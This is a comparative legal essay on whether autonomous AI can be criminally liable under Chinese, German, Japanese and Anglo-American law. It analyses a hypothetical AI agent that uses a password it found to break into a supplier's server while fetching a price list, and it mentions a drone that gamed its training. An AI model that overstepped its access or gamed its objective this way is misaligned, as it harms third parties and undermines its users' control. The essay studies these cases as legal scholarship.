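# Criminal liability for autonomous AI in Chinese, German, Japanese and Anglo-American law

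## What the law requires of a criminal defendant

Criminal law scholars in China, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States debate who should be criminally liable when an AI system causes harm with some independence from the people who built it or use it. They ask whether the system could itself commit a crime and be punished for it and, if not, which people or companies should answer for the harm. They start from different legal ideas of what makes up a crime.

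No court in any of these countries can convict an AI system today. According to Tatjana Hörnle's *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* (2024), a criminal suspect is a human being or, in some legal systems, a company. Among the countries here, only Germany limits criminal convictions to humans. In *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, Sachoulidou (2024) found no major initiative to adapt criminal liability to AI in the European Union or in most national legal orders. A scholar who writes that an AI "can" be a criminal is therefore usually proposing or predicting a change in the law, and opponents are arguing against that change.

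### Act, culpability, punishment

A criminal subject is someone or something that the law can treat as committing an offence, bearing culpability for it and undergoing punishment. Whether an entity can do each of these is a separate question, but the literature often treats the three questions as one.

One question is whether an AI can act in the legal sense. Criminal law does not punish wishes or mere events such as landslides. Legal systems have no common definition of an act, but Sachoulidou finds some agreement that it is something a person does, or fails to do despite a legal duty, that has some social relevance and comes from self-reflection and free will. Another question is whether an AI can be culpable, meaning personally blameworthy for a wrongful act. German lawyers call culpability *Schuld* and Japanese lawyers call it *sekinin*. The last question is whether punishing a machine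 could serve any of the purposes for which states punish people.

Acting, being to blame and being punishable do not always go together, even in ordinary cases. A four-year-old who sets fire to a curtain has acted, but no court will blame the child. An arsonist who dies before trial acted and was to blame, but can no longer be punished. Weigend's *Forms of Robot Liability* notes that everyone knows a company cannot physically act, form an intent or understand what punishment means, yet many countries convict companies.

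Sachoulidou's account of an act shows how easily the question of whether a machine acts merges with the question of whether it is culpable. If an act must come from free will, a machine without free will cannot act, and the question of culpability never arises. A lawyer who defines an act as conduct that a system steers towards a goal may accept that an AI acts and consider free will under culpability instead. Two scholars can therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree on whether it "acts", because only one of them includes free will in the definition of an act.

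The principal punishments in Japan's *Penal Code* (1907), as translated by Japanese Law Translation, are death, confinement and fines of several grades. Each depends on the convict having life, liberty or money to lose. The code covers machines only as objects, which a court may confiscate if the offender used them to commit the crime.

When an AI fails all the tests for a criminal subject, a human behind it may or may not be culpable. The main themes of Giannini's doctoral thesis, *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, are legal personhood, causation and the guilty mind. Causation can be difficult to establish because nobody may be able to trace the harm to a particular programmer, producer or user.

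### How each system takes an offence apart

Offences require different degrees of fault. Intent means knowing what one's conduct will bring about and willing it. Recklessness means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk. Negligence means failing to take due care against a foreseeable harm. Under strict liability, the prosecution need not prove fault for at least one element of the offence. German and Japanese law have no separate category of recklessness. A person who foresees a harm and accepts it acts with conditional intent, which counts as intent, while a person who foresees the same harm but trusts that it will not happen acts negligently.

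Germany and Japan use a three-step analysis. Lawyers first ask whether the conduct fits the statutory definition of the offence. If it does, they ask whether it was unlawful, which it normally was unless the actor had a justification such as self-defence. If it was unlawful, they ask whether the actor was culpable. At this step, German law excuses all children under fourteen, as well as people whom a serious mental disorder leaves unable to see that their act is unlawful or to act on that insight. Japan's code likewise exempts acts due to insanity, according to CJAD's *Insanity*, an entry in a University of Nottingham database of national laws.

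The order matters because conduct can be unlawful even when the actor is not to blame. Someone attacked by a psychotic stranger may defend himself, since the attack is unlawful whatever the attacker's state of mind. Hörnle raises the same point about a drone that spies on a garden, where the garden's owner can plead self-defence for shooting it down only if an "unlawful attack" need not come from a human being.

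English and American lawyers divide an offence into actus reus, the prohibited conduct, and mens rea, the mental state that the offence requires. The prosecution must prove both. The defendant may then raise a defence. Defences include both the justifications that a German lawyer would examine at the second step and the excuses, such as insanity, that belong to the third. Mens rea is also narrower than *Schuld*. It concerns whether the defendant had the particular intent or knowledge that the offence names, while the wider question of whether the defendant deserves blame is left mostly to the defences and the sentence. Some Anglo-American offences, chiefly regulatory ones, impose strict liability. Hörnle suggests that a legal system that wanted to make robots criminally liable might start with these offences.

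China's traditional scheme has four elements: the protected interest that the crime harms, the outward conduct and its result, the subject who commits the crime, and the subject's intent or negligence. All four must be present, but a lawyer may examine them in any order and revisit any of them. To count as a subject, a human being must have recognition and control capacity, the ability to understand what their act means and to control it. In *The Theory of Legal Structure of Crime of China*, Sun calls the four-element scheme the prevailing theory in China and describes a lively dispute between its defenders and supporters of a staged system modelled on German and Japanese law.

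Chen Xingliang (陈兴良, 2011), in *构成要件* ("The Constitutive Elements"), sees the four-element scheme's lack of ordered stages as its basic difference from the three-step scheme, and blames this on a misreading. Soviet jurists took *Tatbestand*, the German term for the statutory definition of an offence, to mean the sum of all conditions for a crime, and Chinese jurists adopted their reading. Sun traces the four elements through Russia to the German jurist Berner, and notes that the Republic of China had adopted the three steps from Germany and Japan before the People's Republic existed. The three steps therefore have some claim to be the older Chinese tradition, and the dispute is not simply between a native scheme and a foreign one.

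Chinese scholars have not settled on a remedy. *現代中国の犯罪体系の行方* (孫) ("The Future of the Crime System in Modern China"), a study in Japanese, compares the proposals of four leading scholars: Zhang Mingkai would transplant the foreign system, Li Hong would keep the Chinese one, Zhou Guangquan would improve it, and Chen would combine transplanting with rebuilding. An English-language defence of the existing Chinese system, *The structure of crimes in China not to be restructured* (2008), argued that the German and Japanese model has internal conflicts of its own.

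The four-element scheme treats the subject of a crime as a separate element, so a Chinese lawyer naturally asks whether an AI could be a criminal subject. The three-step scheme has no such element, so a German or Japanese lawyer asks whether a machine can perform an act and, later, whether it can bear culpability.

### An agent enters a server

Suppose an employee tells an AI agent to find a supplier's current price list. (An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps it chooses itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line.) The list is not on the employer's drives, so the agent goes to the supplier's server and reaches a login page. It finds another person's password in an old script, enters it, copies the file and reports that the task is done. Nobody told it to break in or forbade it to. The case is invented, but AI agents did enter real systems without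 permission in 2026.

Under the *Act on Prohibition of Unauthorized Computer Access* (1999), as translated by Japanese Law Translation, a person commits unauthorised access by entering someone else's identification code over a network to open a restricted computer, or by sending it other information or commands that evade the restriction, unless the administrator or, where a code is used, its rightful holder consents. The agent's outward conduct closely fits the first of these descriptions. The prohibition applies to "any person", and the penalty is up to three years' imprisonment or a fine of up to one million yen. If "any person" means only humans, the agent falls outside the offence. Even if the phrase includes the agent, a conviction would still require *sekinin*, and today's doctrine offers no way to find it in a machine. The Act also has no clause that makes companies liable, so the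 employer cannot be convicted under it as a company.

Section 202a of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who gains unauthorised access to specially protected data by getting round the protection. On the traditional view, the agent cannot commit this offence because only a human being can perform an act. If the law did accept that the agent could act, the next question would be intent. The agent's records might show that it registered the login page as a barrier and chose a way past it, which looks something like the knowledge and will that make up intent. Its harmless purpose would not make the access lawful. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), the German computer science society, complains that the computer offences apply even to well-meaning outsiders who look for security holes in order to report them.

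In the German analysis, culpability is the decisive obstacle to holding a robot criminally liable. Weigend argues that present-day robots cannot make free decisions, feel punished or connect a sanction with something they did wrong. Hörnle agrees that a guilty robot would not fit the traditional idea of culpability (*Schuld*), but calls the appeal to tradition "at best a weak argument", because criminal law has adapted to changes in the world before.

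In Britain and the United States, a prosecution would fail at the start because a defendant must be a legal person and an AI system is not one. If a legislature removed that formal obstacle, the case would get further than it does in Germany. Entering the server would be the actus reus, and for mens rea the court would look for intent to gain access and knowledge that the access was unauthorised. Weigend quotes a proposal by the American scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch that the law might "deem" some AIs to have the functional equivalent of the reasoning that shows disregard for other people's interests. A court that accepted this could reach a verdict without asking whether the agent deserved blame, and the difficulty would arise at sentencing instead.

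Under China's four elements, the supplier has suffered harm to an interest that the law protects, and the conduct looks like an intrusion. But there is no subject, and without a subject there can be no intent, so a lawyer applying the four elements would conclude that no crime took place. A Chinese lawyer who prefers the three steps would reach the same conclusion by reasoning as a German lawyer would.

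The remaining possible defendant is the employee, who wanted only a price list. An employee who wanted the break-in and used the agent to commit it would clearly be liable, because, as Hörnle explains, a person who commits a crime with a tool is liable whether the tool is a gun or has some features of intelligence. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention obliges states to punish access to a computer system "without right" only when it is intentional, and German law punishes negligence only where a statute expressly provides for it, which section 202a does not. A prosecutor could argue conditional intent, meaning that the employee foresaw a break-in and accepted it. Sachoulidou, following the German scholar Susanne Beck, doubts that a general awareness that an AI system might do damage is enough.

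So on these facts, the intrusion may not be anyone's crime, even though it would have been a crime if the employee had typed in the password. Lawyers call it a responsibility gap when an AI causes harm and no human or company meets the conditions for liability.

### Why the question has become urgent

When machines did only what their programmers had written, any harm they caused was either the programmers' misconduct or an accident. Weigend gives two reasons why this no longer holds. First, many people in several firms contribute to one product, so it can be hard to find the source of a defect, let alone the person to blame for it. Second, many systems now learn from experience, so nobody can fully predict or explain their behavior.

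Weigend gives the example of a drone whose trainers wanted it to stay inside a circle and head for the centre. Whenever it left the circle, it shut down and someone carried it back in. The drone learned to fly out whenever it came near the edge, because it would then be carried back inside. Nobody had programmed it to leave. The training was arguably careless, but it is hard to see in it the kind of fault that states punish with prison.

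This does not require machines with human-like minds. Giannini observes that systems built for particular tasks already work without supervision and can change their own rules of action while they run, so no one has the degree of control that blame normally requires. The user of an AI agent has even less control, since they supply a goal and leave the steps to the machine. In the server case, the only criminal step is one that no human chose.

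In 2024 Sachoulidou still considered it at least premature to discuss legal personhood for AI, because existing systems could perform only one or a few tasks and had neither self-awareness nor purposes of their own. General-purpose agents now carry out long and varied work, which weakens the first reason. Such work doesn't show that they have self-awareness or purposes of their own, and much of the legal argument is about whether a machine would need these to be a criminal.

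## China: the dispute over strong AI as a criminal subject

Chinese criminal lawyers generally treat today's AI systems as tools and look for a culpable person among those who built or used them. They disagree about whether strong AI could be a criminal subject. In this literature, strong AI has a consciousness and will of its own, while weak AI only carries out what people designed it to do.

### Liu Xianquan's case for a new criminal subject

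The main advocate of treating strong AI as a criminal subject is Liu Xianquan, a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. He set out his argument in an article (Liu Xianquan, 2019) that also appeared in Japanese as *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷* ("Changes in Criminal Responsibility in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"). He divides the history of robots into three stages. Ordinary robots, such as cash machines and factory arms, follow fixed programs. Weak AI learns from data but stays within limits that people have set. He expects that strong AI, the future stage, will have its own consciousness and will, and will decide and act on them.

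With each stage, the machine's capacity for recognition and control grows and the human share in its acts shrinks. Liu Xianquan estimates that the "human" element makes up 10 to 30 per cent of an ordinary robot, perhaps 50 to 70 per cent of weak AI and 90 per cent or more of strong AI. He gives no way of measuring these shares, but his argument depends only on the principle that free decision is the core of criminal capacity, so that if the decision passes from a human to a machine, liability must pass too.

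Liu Xianquan distinguishes fraud from theft in cases involving simple devices such as cash machines. He considers it fraud to use another person's card with the right code, because this deceives the machine's recognition function, through which the bank's own will operates. In 2006, a faulty cash machine let Xu Ting withdraw more than 170,000 yuan from an account that held about 170 yuan. Xu used his own card and code and deceived nobody. Liu compares this with taking money from a mentally ill person, which is theft.

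For weak AI, he divides liability between developer and user. If a developer builds a robot that is good only for crime and the user knows this, both are liable for an intentional offence. A user who believed the robot was lawful is liable at most for negligence. If a developer carelessly leaves a defect and a user exploits it on purpose, the user is liable for an intentional offence and the developer for a negligent one. When a fully driverless car breaks the traffic rules and causes an accident, he would hold its designer responsible, since the passengers had no part in the driving. If the harm comes from limits of the technology that nobody could have foreseen, he calls it an accident and holds no one liable, so he accepts some responsibility gap at this stage.

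Strong AI changes the result because the machine, rather than the people behind it, makes the decision. Liu Xianquan thinks it wrong to punish only the designer or user in that case. He argues that a strong AI would have recognition capacity because it could perceive facts through its sensors and use the ethical and legal rules it contains to judge what its act means. It would have control capacity because it could decide whether to act. In an earlier article, he and Hu Hejia limited criminal liability to robots that have formed their own consciousness and will through deep learning and have done serious harm outside the scope of their program. If such a robot acted with a human, both would be liable under the ordinary rules on joint crime.

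Liu Xianquan adds that China already convicts companies, and that a strong AI, as an individual with a will, would be more like a human being than a company is. He also cites two foreign examples, which carry less weight. The European Parliament discussed making the most complex robots "electronic persons" so that they could pay for damage they caused, which concerns compensation, not guilt. Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a talking robot called Sophia. Liu admits that neither example involves a machine with a will of its own.

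Opponents object that no penalty in the Chinese Criminal Code fits a machine. The code takes away life, liberty, property or political rights, and a robot has none of these. Liu Xianquan replies that this puts the punishment before the crime. The Criminal Code of 1979 left companies out partly because its main penalties did not suit them, and the legislature later brought them in and provided a suitable way to punish them. It could do the same for strong AI, and he proposes a graduated scale of penalties:

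| Type of strong AI | Penalty | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Without a body | Delete data | Removes the information it needed for the crime, which he compares to cutting off a murderer's hands |
| Without a body | Modify the program | Limits its learning and access to data, so that it can act only under human control |
| Without a body | Delete the program | Ends its existence, like the death penalty |
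| With a body | Restrict or remove its freedom of movement | Confines it while people teach it ethical and legal rules again |
| With a body | Destroy it | For machines that cannot be reformed |

If the law one day gave such machines property or political rights, courts could also fine them or take those rights away.

Modifying the program is an odd penalty because, by Liu Xianquan's own description, it removes the independent capacity for recognition and control that made the machine a criminal subject. Prison is supposed to make a human offender better able to choose to obey the law, whereas modification would reduce the machine to weak AI, which has no such choice.

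The condition that the AI must act outside its program is also hard to apply. When the agent in the price-list example entered another person's password, its program contained no instruction to do so, yet it was still doing the job the employee had given it. Liu Xianquan would presumably class it as weak AI and keep looking for a culpable human. His test suits a machine that adopts its own purpose, but it gives no clear answer when a machine chooses a criminal way to achieve a purpose someone else gave it.

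Although strong AI does not exist, he argues that lawyers should settle the matter now as a precaution. If they prepare for strong AI and it never comes, they will have worried for nothing. If it comes and they have not prepared, people may already have lost control of it, and criminal legislation takes a long time. He trusts the warnings of the physicist Stephen Hawking over the reassurances of businessmen such as Robin Li, the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu, who he thinks have profits in mind. This argument supports some kind of preparation, but it does not show that the preparation should be a criminal trial. People would need a reliable way to shut down a machine that had escaped their control, which does not require convicting it.

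### Could a machine ever have the capacity?

Ye Liangfang of Zhejiang University thinks most of Liu Xianquan's opponents concede too much. They argue that today's AI is too primitive to be a criminal, which Liu Xianquan never disputed, and leave open that a later AI might be one. In *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is AI a Qualified Subject of Criminal Responsibility?"), Ye (2019) defends a "thorough denial", arguing that no AI can ever be a criminal subject because nobody can build a machine with a human mind.

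Ye starts with cognition, arguing that machines do well only in single fields. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo won by combining large amounts of data with brute calculation, but they lacked the common sense that people acquire over more than ten years of growing up. A three-year-old knows that picking up a toy block changes its position and not its colour, whereas a programmer would have to write out every such fact for the machine. This part of the argument has not lasted, because a single general-purpose model now writes software, translates and answers legal questions without anyone having written out the background facts for it.

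The argument about consciousness matters more for criminal law, because Ye ties control capacity to free will, and free will to consciousness. Researchers have hoped to produce consciousness by copying the brain, giving machines a child's curiosity, or linking brains to computers. Ye expects all three approaches to fail, arguing that the brain is too complex to copy, that learning programs only react to situations, and that consciousness develops together with a human life, which a machine does not have. Ye also notes that a driverless car does not move until a human starts it, and argues that people who expect machines to have free will cannot also claim that humans will always be able to switch them off.

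The fact that humans can switch a machine off proves little about whether it has a will, since prison guards also have power over people who certainly have wills. The claim that no machine will ever be conscious has a larger problem. Ye stresses that scientists know very little about how consciousness arises, which is as good a reason to doubt anyone who rules out a conscious machine for all time as it is to doubt anyone who announces one.

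Ye's last argument is about emotion. Following the philosopher Jeremy Bentham and the German jurist Feuerbach, Ye holds that punishment prevents crime by threatening a pain greater than the pleasure the crime would bring. A machine feels neither, so it cannot fear the deletion of its data. Some supporters of AI liability reply that European courts once tried animals. A church court in Autun, France, tried rats in 1522 for destroying crops, and the legal scholar William Ewald counted more than two hundred recorded animal trials in western Europe between the ninth and nineteenth centuries. Ye answers that these trials made sense only while people believed they worked, and that citing them as a model means accepting a step backwards.

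Shi Fang had already denied AI the status of a criminal subject in 2018, on a ground that depends less on forecasts. In a passage that Ye quotes, Shi argues that AI lacks the autonomy in recognising and controlling its conduct that criminal law requires, and therefore lacks the purposive reason that makes human beings answerable for what they do. On this view, AI has no relationship to norms, and greater intelligence would not give it one. Shi also doubts that any physical measure against a machine could work as punishment or comfort the victim.

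Liu Renwen develops the same argument in *知的エージェントをめぐる刑事上のリスク及びその責任帰属* ("The Criminal Risks of Intelligent Agents and the Attribution of Responsibility for Them"), arguing that the capacity for recognition and control is necessary but not sufficient for being a criminal subject. Animals also perceive things and control their movements, but nobody prosecutes them. Criminal law requires a capacity with social content, which is the ability to understand what a prohibition means and to take it as a reason not to act.

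This denial would hold for every future machine only if recognition and control count solely in human beings. In that case Liu Xianquan is wrong by definition, whatever machines can do. If they count in any being that can take a legal prohibition as a reason not to act, the question is again one of fact, and some future machine might qualify. Liu Renwen relies on both versions of the argument. He describes the required capacity in terms that a machine could in principle meet, but he also writes that only humans can be responsible subjects in criminal law.

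### False problems, real risks

Liu Yanhong (2019), of Southeast University in Nanjing, attacked the whole field of research in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A Critique of Anti-Intellectualism in AI Legal Scholarship"). She charged that her colleagues were labelling ordinary machines "AI" and then solving problems that did not exist. They often cited the death of a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015, which the press called a killing by a robot. Liu replied that the worker had set off an automatic procedure in factory equipment, so the death was an ordinary industrial accident. She made the same complaint about cash machines, which China has had since 1987. Lawyers were arguing about whether one can deceive a machine long before anyone called it an AI question.

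Liu Yanhong is equally critical of those who based theories on the robot Sophia. AI experts dismissed Sophia as a show, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee called its citizenship an insult to humanity. Liu also notes that Saudi Arabia gave a "female" robot citizenship when Saudi women could not yet drive on their own.

She objects that repair shops delete data, change programs and scrap devices every day without first finding the device guilty, so Liu Xianquan's penalties are not really punishments. In her view, these measures are justified because they fix the fault. They express no blame, and the machine, unlike an ant, feels no pain from them. She answers the precautionary argument by saying that if lawyers should legislate for anything that might one day exist, they should also write rules for aliens. She adds that if strong AI does turn out to be cleverer than people and free to act, it may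 not accept the penalties today's lawyers have designed for it.

Liu Yanhong's criticism of the examples was fair in 2019, but it has weakened as the machines have changed. She insists that real AI must be autonomous and not merely automatic, and takes from the Israeli scholar Gabriel Hallevy five properties of an intelligent entity: communication, self-knowledge, knowledge of the world, pursuit of goals and creativity. A cash machine has hardly any of these. An AI agent that looks for a price list, meets a login page and thinks of a way round it communicates, uses knowledge of the world, pursues a goal and finds new means to reach it. Only its self-knowledge remains clearly in doubt. The harm such an agent causes is no longer hypothetical, whether or not the agent should be a criminal subject.

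Liu Renwen agrees with Liu Yanhong that AI should not be a criminal subject, but he answered her with a list of real deaths, including that of a pedestrian killed by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in 2018. He argued that existing doctrine could handle weakly autonomous systems but would be hard to apply to strongly autonomous ones. He proposed security measures, which are orders a court can make against a dangerous person or thing without assigning blame. If there was evidence that an AI system had caused serious harm and would continue to do so, a court would take expert advice and order that the danger be removed.

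In practice, a court could then order much the same measures that Liu Xianquan proposes, such as deleting data or destroying the machine, without first finding the AI guilty. Liu therefore has to show that a guilty verdict achieves something that removing the danger does not. He explains at length why a strong AI would deserve punishment, but says little in his article about what blaming it would add.

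### Turning to the companies

Yu Chong, of the China University of Political Science and Law, argues that criminal law should judge the conduct of the people and companies that develop AI, not the "conduct" of the AI itself (*刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路*, "Assessing AI in Criminal Law from the Perspective of Criminal Compliance", 2019). He considers making AI a criminal subject a form of giving up, because it treats algorithms as unknowable and ignores which human choices in the data and design led to the harm. One of his examples of harm resulting from such choices is a Microsoft chatbot that the company withdrew within 24 hours for racist and sexist messages.

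Yu's remedy is a compliance programme, an internal system by which a company finds and reduces its risk of committing crimes. A company would assess its product's risks, make senior managers responsible for preventing them, employ independent compliance staff, and record how it collected and used its data. If the programme worked, the company would receive a lighter punishment or none. If the company knew of unlawful conduct that it could have prevented and did nothing, it could be liable for failing to act. Yu's model is an existing Chinese offence, the refusal of internet service providers to carry out their network security duties.

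In the price-list case, a prosecutor would ask whether the developer had tested if the agent uses passwords it finds by chance, and what the company did with the results, rather than what the agent intended. Courts can investigate these questions. But this approach depends on developers being able to explain their systems, which Yu treats as a legal duty and expects technology to make possible. Researchers can still explain only part of what happens inside a large model. Yu accepts that human control weakens once a system is in use, and the longer it runs. He also excludes harm that developers could not control from the compliance duty, so a careful company would go unpunished for such harm, and no one else would be liable either.

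A few scholars have looked at how the AI affects its human user. Pang and Olkhovik (2022), in *Criminal Liability for Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, which compares Russia and China, ask how far the machine influences the person's ability to understand and control what they are doing. If it has no influence, they would hold the person liable. If it partly shapes the person's judgement, they would hold the makers and designers liable under a relatively strict standard. If it controls the person's judgement, they would not hold the person liable. Under this approach, recognition and control capacity are assessed in the human, as they always have been in Chinese law. It does not resolve cases in which an agent works alone while its user is doing something else.

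Pang and Olkhovik also show how much existing law already covers. In what Chinese media called the country's first crime committed with AI, the offenders trained a program to read distorted-text CAPTCHAs and used it to obtain people's accounts and passwords. The law on illegally obtaining personal information easily covered this, because humans had planned the crime and used the program to carry it out.

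### An actor that cannot be culpable

Wu Yisen (2025), a postdoctoral researcher at Renmin University in Beijing, looks for a position between the two camps in *人工智能犯罪归责的行为主体论路径* ("The Behavioral Subject Theory Approach to Liability Attribution for AI-Related Crimes"). Wu argues that those who would make AI a criminal subject cannot say when their theory should begin to apply, while those who see AI as a tool have no adequate account of a machine that acts autonomously.

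Wu distinguishes the subject who performs an act from the subject who can bear criminal responsibility for it, and argues that an AI, like a small child, can be the first without being the second. Wu relies on the social theory of action, under which the test is whether conduct has social significance. An AI's behaviour would count as an act if the AI had autonomous awareness at the time and the behaviour was socially equivalent to a human act. The AI would not be punished, but a case with one actor under the tool theory would have two or more.

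This matters for the people involved because criminal law has rules for situations with several actors. Wu mentions three. Under the rule on excess, a participant in a crime is not liable for a further crime that another participant commits beyond the common plan. Supervisory negligence is the careless supervision of someone else who then causes harm. The principle of reliance allows a careful person to trust that others will behave properly. These rules make little sense for an ordinary tool such as a hammer, which nobody supervises or shares a plan with.

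In the price-list case, the employee planned only to obtain a document, and the agent added a break-in. Under the excess rule, the break-in would fall outside the employee's plan. A court could then ask separately whether the employer had supervised the agent properly and whether the employee was entitled to rely on the developer's safeguards. A lawyer who saw the agent as a tool could reach some of the same results by examining the employee's intent, but would have no rule that dealt directly with the agent's choice.

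Wu's account has two difficulties. The first is the requirement of autonomous awareness. If it means consciousness, Ye's objection applies to Wu as much as to Liu Xianquan, and the agent in the example would not be an actor at all. If it means only that the system registers its situation and adjusts its conduct, present agents may well meet it, but then it adds little to the word "autonomy". The second difficulty is who bears the blame. Wu says that as long as legislation does not recognise AI as a responsible subject, the people behind it must bear substitute liability, meaning they answer for what the AI did. Chinese scholars commonly hold that people are liable only for their own fault, and Liu Renwen used this principle to argue against charging developers who had taken every reasonable care. Wu holds that treating the AI as an actor makes it easier to determine what each person should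 answer for. That is plausible for a careless supervisor, but it does not justify punishing someone who was not careless.

### Development and the fear of losing control

The dispute grew quickly because the government had asked for research on legal responsibility for AI. In July 2017 the State Council, China's central government, issued its Next Generation AI Development Plan, which made AI a national strategy. The plan aimed to give China an early lead in the technology, but it also warned that AI could disrupt employment, law, social ethics, privacy and international relations. It called for laws, ethical norms and the capacity to assess and control AI safety. Its tasks included studying civil and criminal responsibility for AI and clarifying AI's "legal subject" and the related rights, duties and responsibilities.

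The phrase "legal subject" can mean that lawmakers should decide whether AI is a legal subject, or which people and companies are the legal subjects responsible for AI. Liu Xianquan's proposals fit the first reading and Yu's fit the second.

Papers on AI and criminal law multiplied from 2017. Liu Yanhong suggested that this was partly a response to the plan's policy signal, and suspected that some authors were chasing citations. Liu Renwen also traced the surge to the plan, but saw it as a legitimate response to a new risk. Both explanations can be true, and government interest helps explain why so many criminal lawyers wrote about AI that did not exist, but it does not show whether their arguments were good.

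The plan's two aims, rapid development and protection against AI's dangers, also appear in the legal arguments. Liu Xianquan wants an AI law that mainly encourages and guides the technology and only secondarily prohibits, but he also fears a machine that could destroy humanity. Making strong AI a criminal subject would serve both aims, because developers would not be liable for what the machine decided alone and the state could reprogram or destroy it. Yu's compliance programme also combines the two aims. It rewards companies for controlling risks, and Yu warns that excessive duties for developers would hold back the technology. The scholars who disagree about whether a machine can be guilty therefore share much of the policy behind their proposals.

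The same tension appears in the work on a Chinese AI law. By June 2026 China had stepped up its research on such legislation and planned to move on to drafting. A 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* argued that the legislation should move from preventing risk to matching AI's abilities with its tasks. It criticised calls for early, strict and general regulation for treating very different risks, including the fear that AI will come to dominate people, as if they would all arrive at once.

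### Generative AI and the debate in 2025 and 2026

Generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images and other content, gave Liu Xianquan a new reason to argue his case. In *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* ("The Development of Generative AI and the Emergence of Criminal Capacity", 2024), he still classed these systems as weak AI. But he argued that lawyers may not permanently rule them out as criminal subjects merely because they are not human, are not alive, have no brain or do not fit the present penalties.

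He then went further, drawing on Immanuel Kant's idea that human beings are subject both to the laws of nature, which determine events from outside, and to the moral law, which a free being gives to itself. He argued that generative AI may also be subject to both, and so one may presume that it could have free will. This presumption is weak, because a system that produces moral reasoning might be following the moral law or might be producing text that resembles the reasoning of people who do. Kant's distinction explains why the difference matters, but it gives a court no way to determine which the system is doing.

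Song Jianing and Guo Dawei (2024) defend the affirmative view more directly in *论强人工智能体的刑事责任主体资格* ("On the Qualification of Strong AI Agents as Subjects of Criminal Responsibility"). They urge lawyers to drop the assumption that only humans can be criminal subjects. They hold that strong AI already has some consciousness and some capacity for recognition and control, and that punishment could deter and educate it. Their claim is stronger than Liu Xianquan's, since he places strong AI in the future.

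Opponents have also repeated and refined their case. In *强人工智能刑事责任主体资格的否定* ("The Negation of Strong AI as a Subject of Criminal Responsibility"), Ren Yanjun and Nie Ran (2024) combine the two kinds of denial. They doubt that strong AI will arrive, and they argue that even if it did, its capacity for recognition and control would have no meaning in criminal law. The second argument does not depend on the first, which is useful because Ye's predictions about cognition have fared badly.

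Philosophers have joined the dispute. Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (2025) trace the history of the concepts of "subject" and "person" in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析* ("An Ontological Analysis of Whether Generative AI Qualifies as a Subject") and conclude that generative AI can be neither. *人工智能体能否成为道德主体？* ("Can an AI Agent Be a Moral Subject?"), published in the social science journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (2026), makes a Marxist argument that people become moral subjects through productive work and their relations with one another, and that AI takes part in neither. On this argument, if society treated AI as a moral subject anyway, people would hand over their own moral judgement, and blaming the machine would hide who really holds power.

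That last worry has a practical side in criminal law. If a court convicted an AI and ordered its program deleted, the company that profited from the system might lose an asset, but it could present itself as a bystander to the machine's crime. Liu Xianquan does not intend this, since he would prosecute developers and users who acted together with the AI. But where their part in the crime is hard to prove, everyone else could more easily shift the blame to a machine that the court can convict.

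In *人工智能时代公民隐私权的刑法保护* ("The Criminal Law Protection of Citizens' Privacy in the Age of AI"), Liu Xianquan (September 2025) still used the same three stages and placed generative AI in the era of weak AI. Evidence about AI systems has not settled the dispute. ShanghaiTech University's strategy note on AI consciousness (2026) finds no firm proof of consciousness in present models, but does find complex internal states that influence what they do. Many criminal lawyers have meanwhile turned to the people who use AI. In *人工智能时代的过失犯论* ("The Theory of Negligence in the Age of AI"), Zhou Guangquan (2026) starts from the premise that using AI always involves people, and asks what they should have done to control its risks.

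## Germany: personal culpability and the scholars who would extend it to machines

Chinese scholars argue mainly about whether a machine could understand and control what it does. Under German law, that ability would not be enough, because a court must also be able to blame the offender personally. Most German scholars think that blaming a machine makes no sense. A minority thinks that a sufficiently advanced machine could deserve blame, or that the law could treat it as though it did.

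### No punishment without culpability

Under the German culpability principle (*Schuldgrundsatz*), a court may punish people only for wrongs they are personally to blame for. Gleß and Weigend (2014), in *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht* ("Intelligent Agents and Criminal Law"), explain that offenders are to blame if they could have avoided the act with an effort the law could reasonably expect of them. Unlike British and American legislatures, the German parliament therefore may not create strict liability offences, which allow courts to punish people who took every care.

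The culpability principle has constitutional rank, although Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, does not spell it out. The Federal Constitutional Court derives it from human dignity, which the Basic Law shields from amendment. In its 2009 judgment on the EU's Treaty of Lisbon, the court therefore held that parliament cannot remove the principle even by amending the constitution. A German lawyer has to ask whether a rule based on human dignity leaves any room for a defendant that has none, while an English lawyer can begin by asking whether convicting an AI would be useful.

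The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, gave the classic account of blame in 1952, in a case about offenders who do not know their act is forbidden. The judges held that human beings have a disposition to "free, responsible, moral self-determination" and, once morally mature, can decide for the law and against wrongdoing. Blaming offenders means reproaching them for choosing wrongdoing instead.

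Gleß and Weigend connect this picture of the offender with Kant. Kant thought that human beings are conscious of themselves and therefore see themselves as subject only to laws that their own reason gives them. After an unlawful act, they can always say that they could have left it undone. Gleß and Weigend add that if people cannot help seeing themselves as responsible, others may hold them responsible too.

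Kant's word for this capacity is autonomy. In the Kantian sense, a person is autonomous if she can examine her own wishes and decide which of them she ought to act on, whereas engineers call a car autonomous if it finds its way without a driver. Gless (2017), in *Von der Verantwortung einer E-Person* ("On the Responsibility of an E-Person"), gives the example of someone who wants chocolate and asks whether it would be better not to want it. She also cites the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that people who think and remember know that they have to live with themselves, and so set limits on what they will do.

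### What an intelligent agent lacks

Gleß and Weigend ask whether an "intelligent agent" could be an offender in this sense. They use the term for a system that looks for patterns in its data, reacts to them and stores the results for later decisions. It does not cover a calculator, or a robotic lawnmower that processes sensor data by fixed rules.

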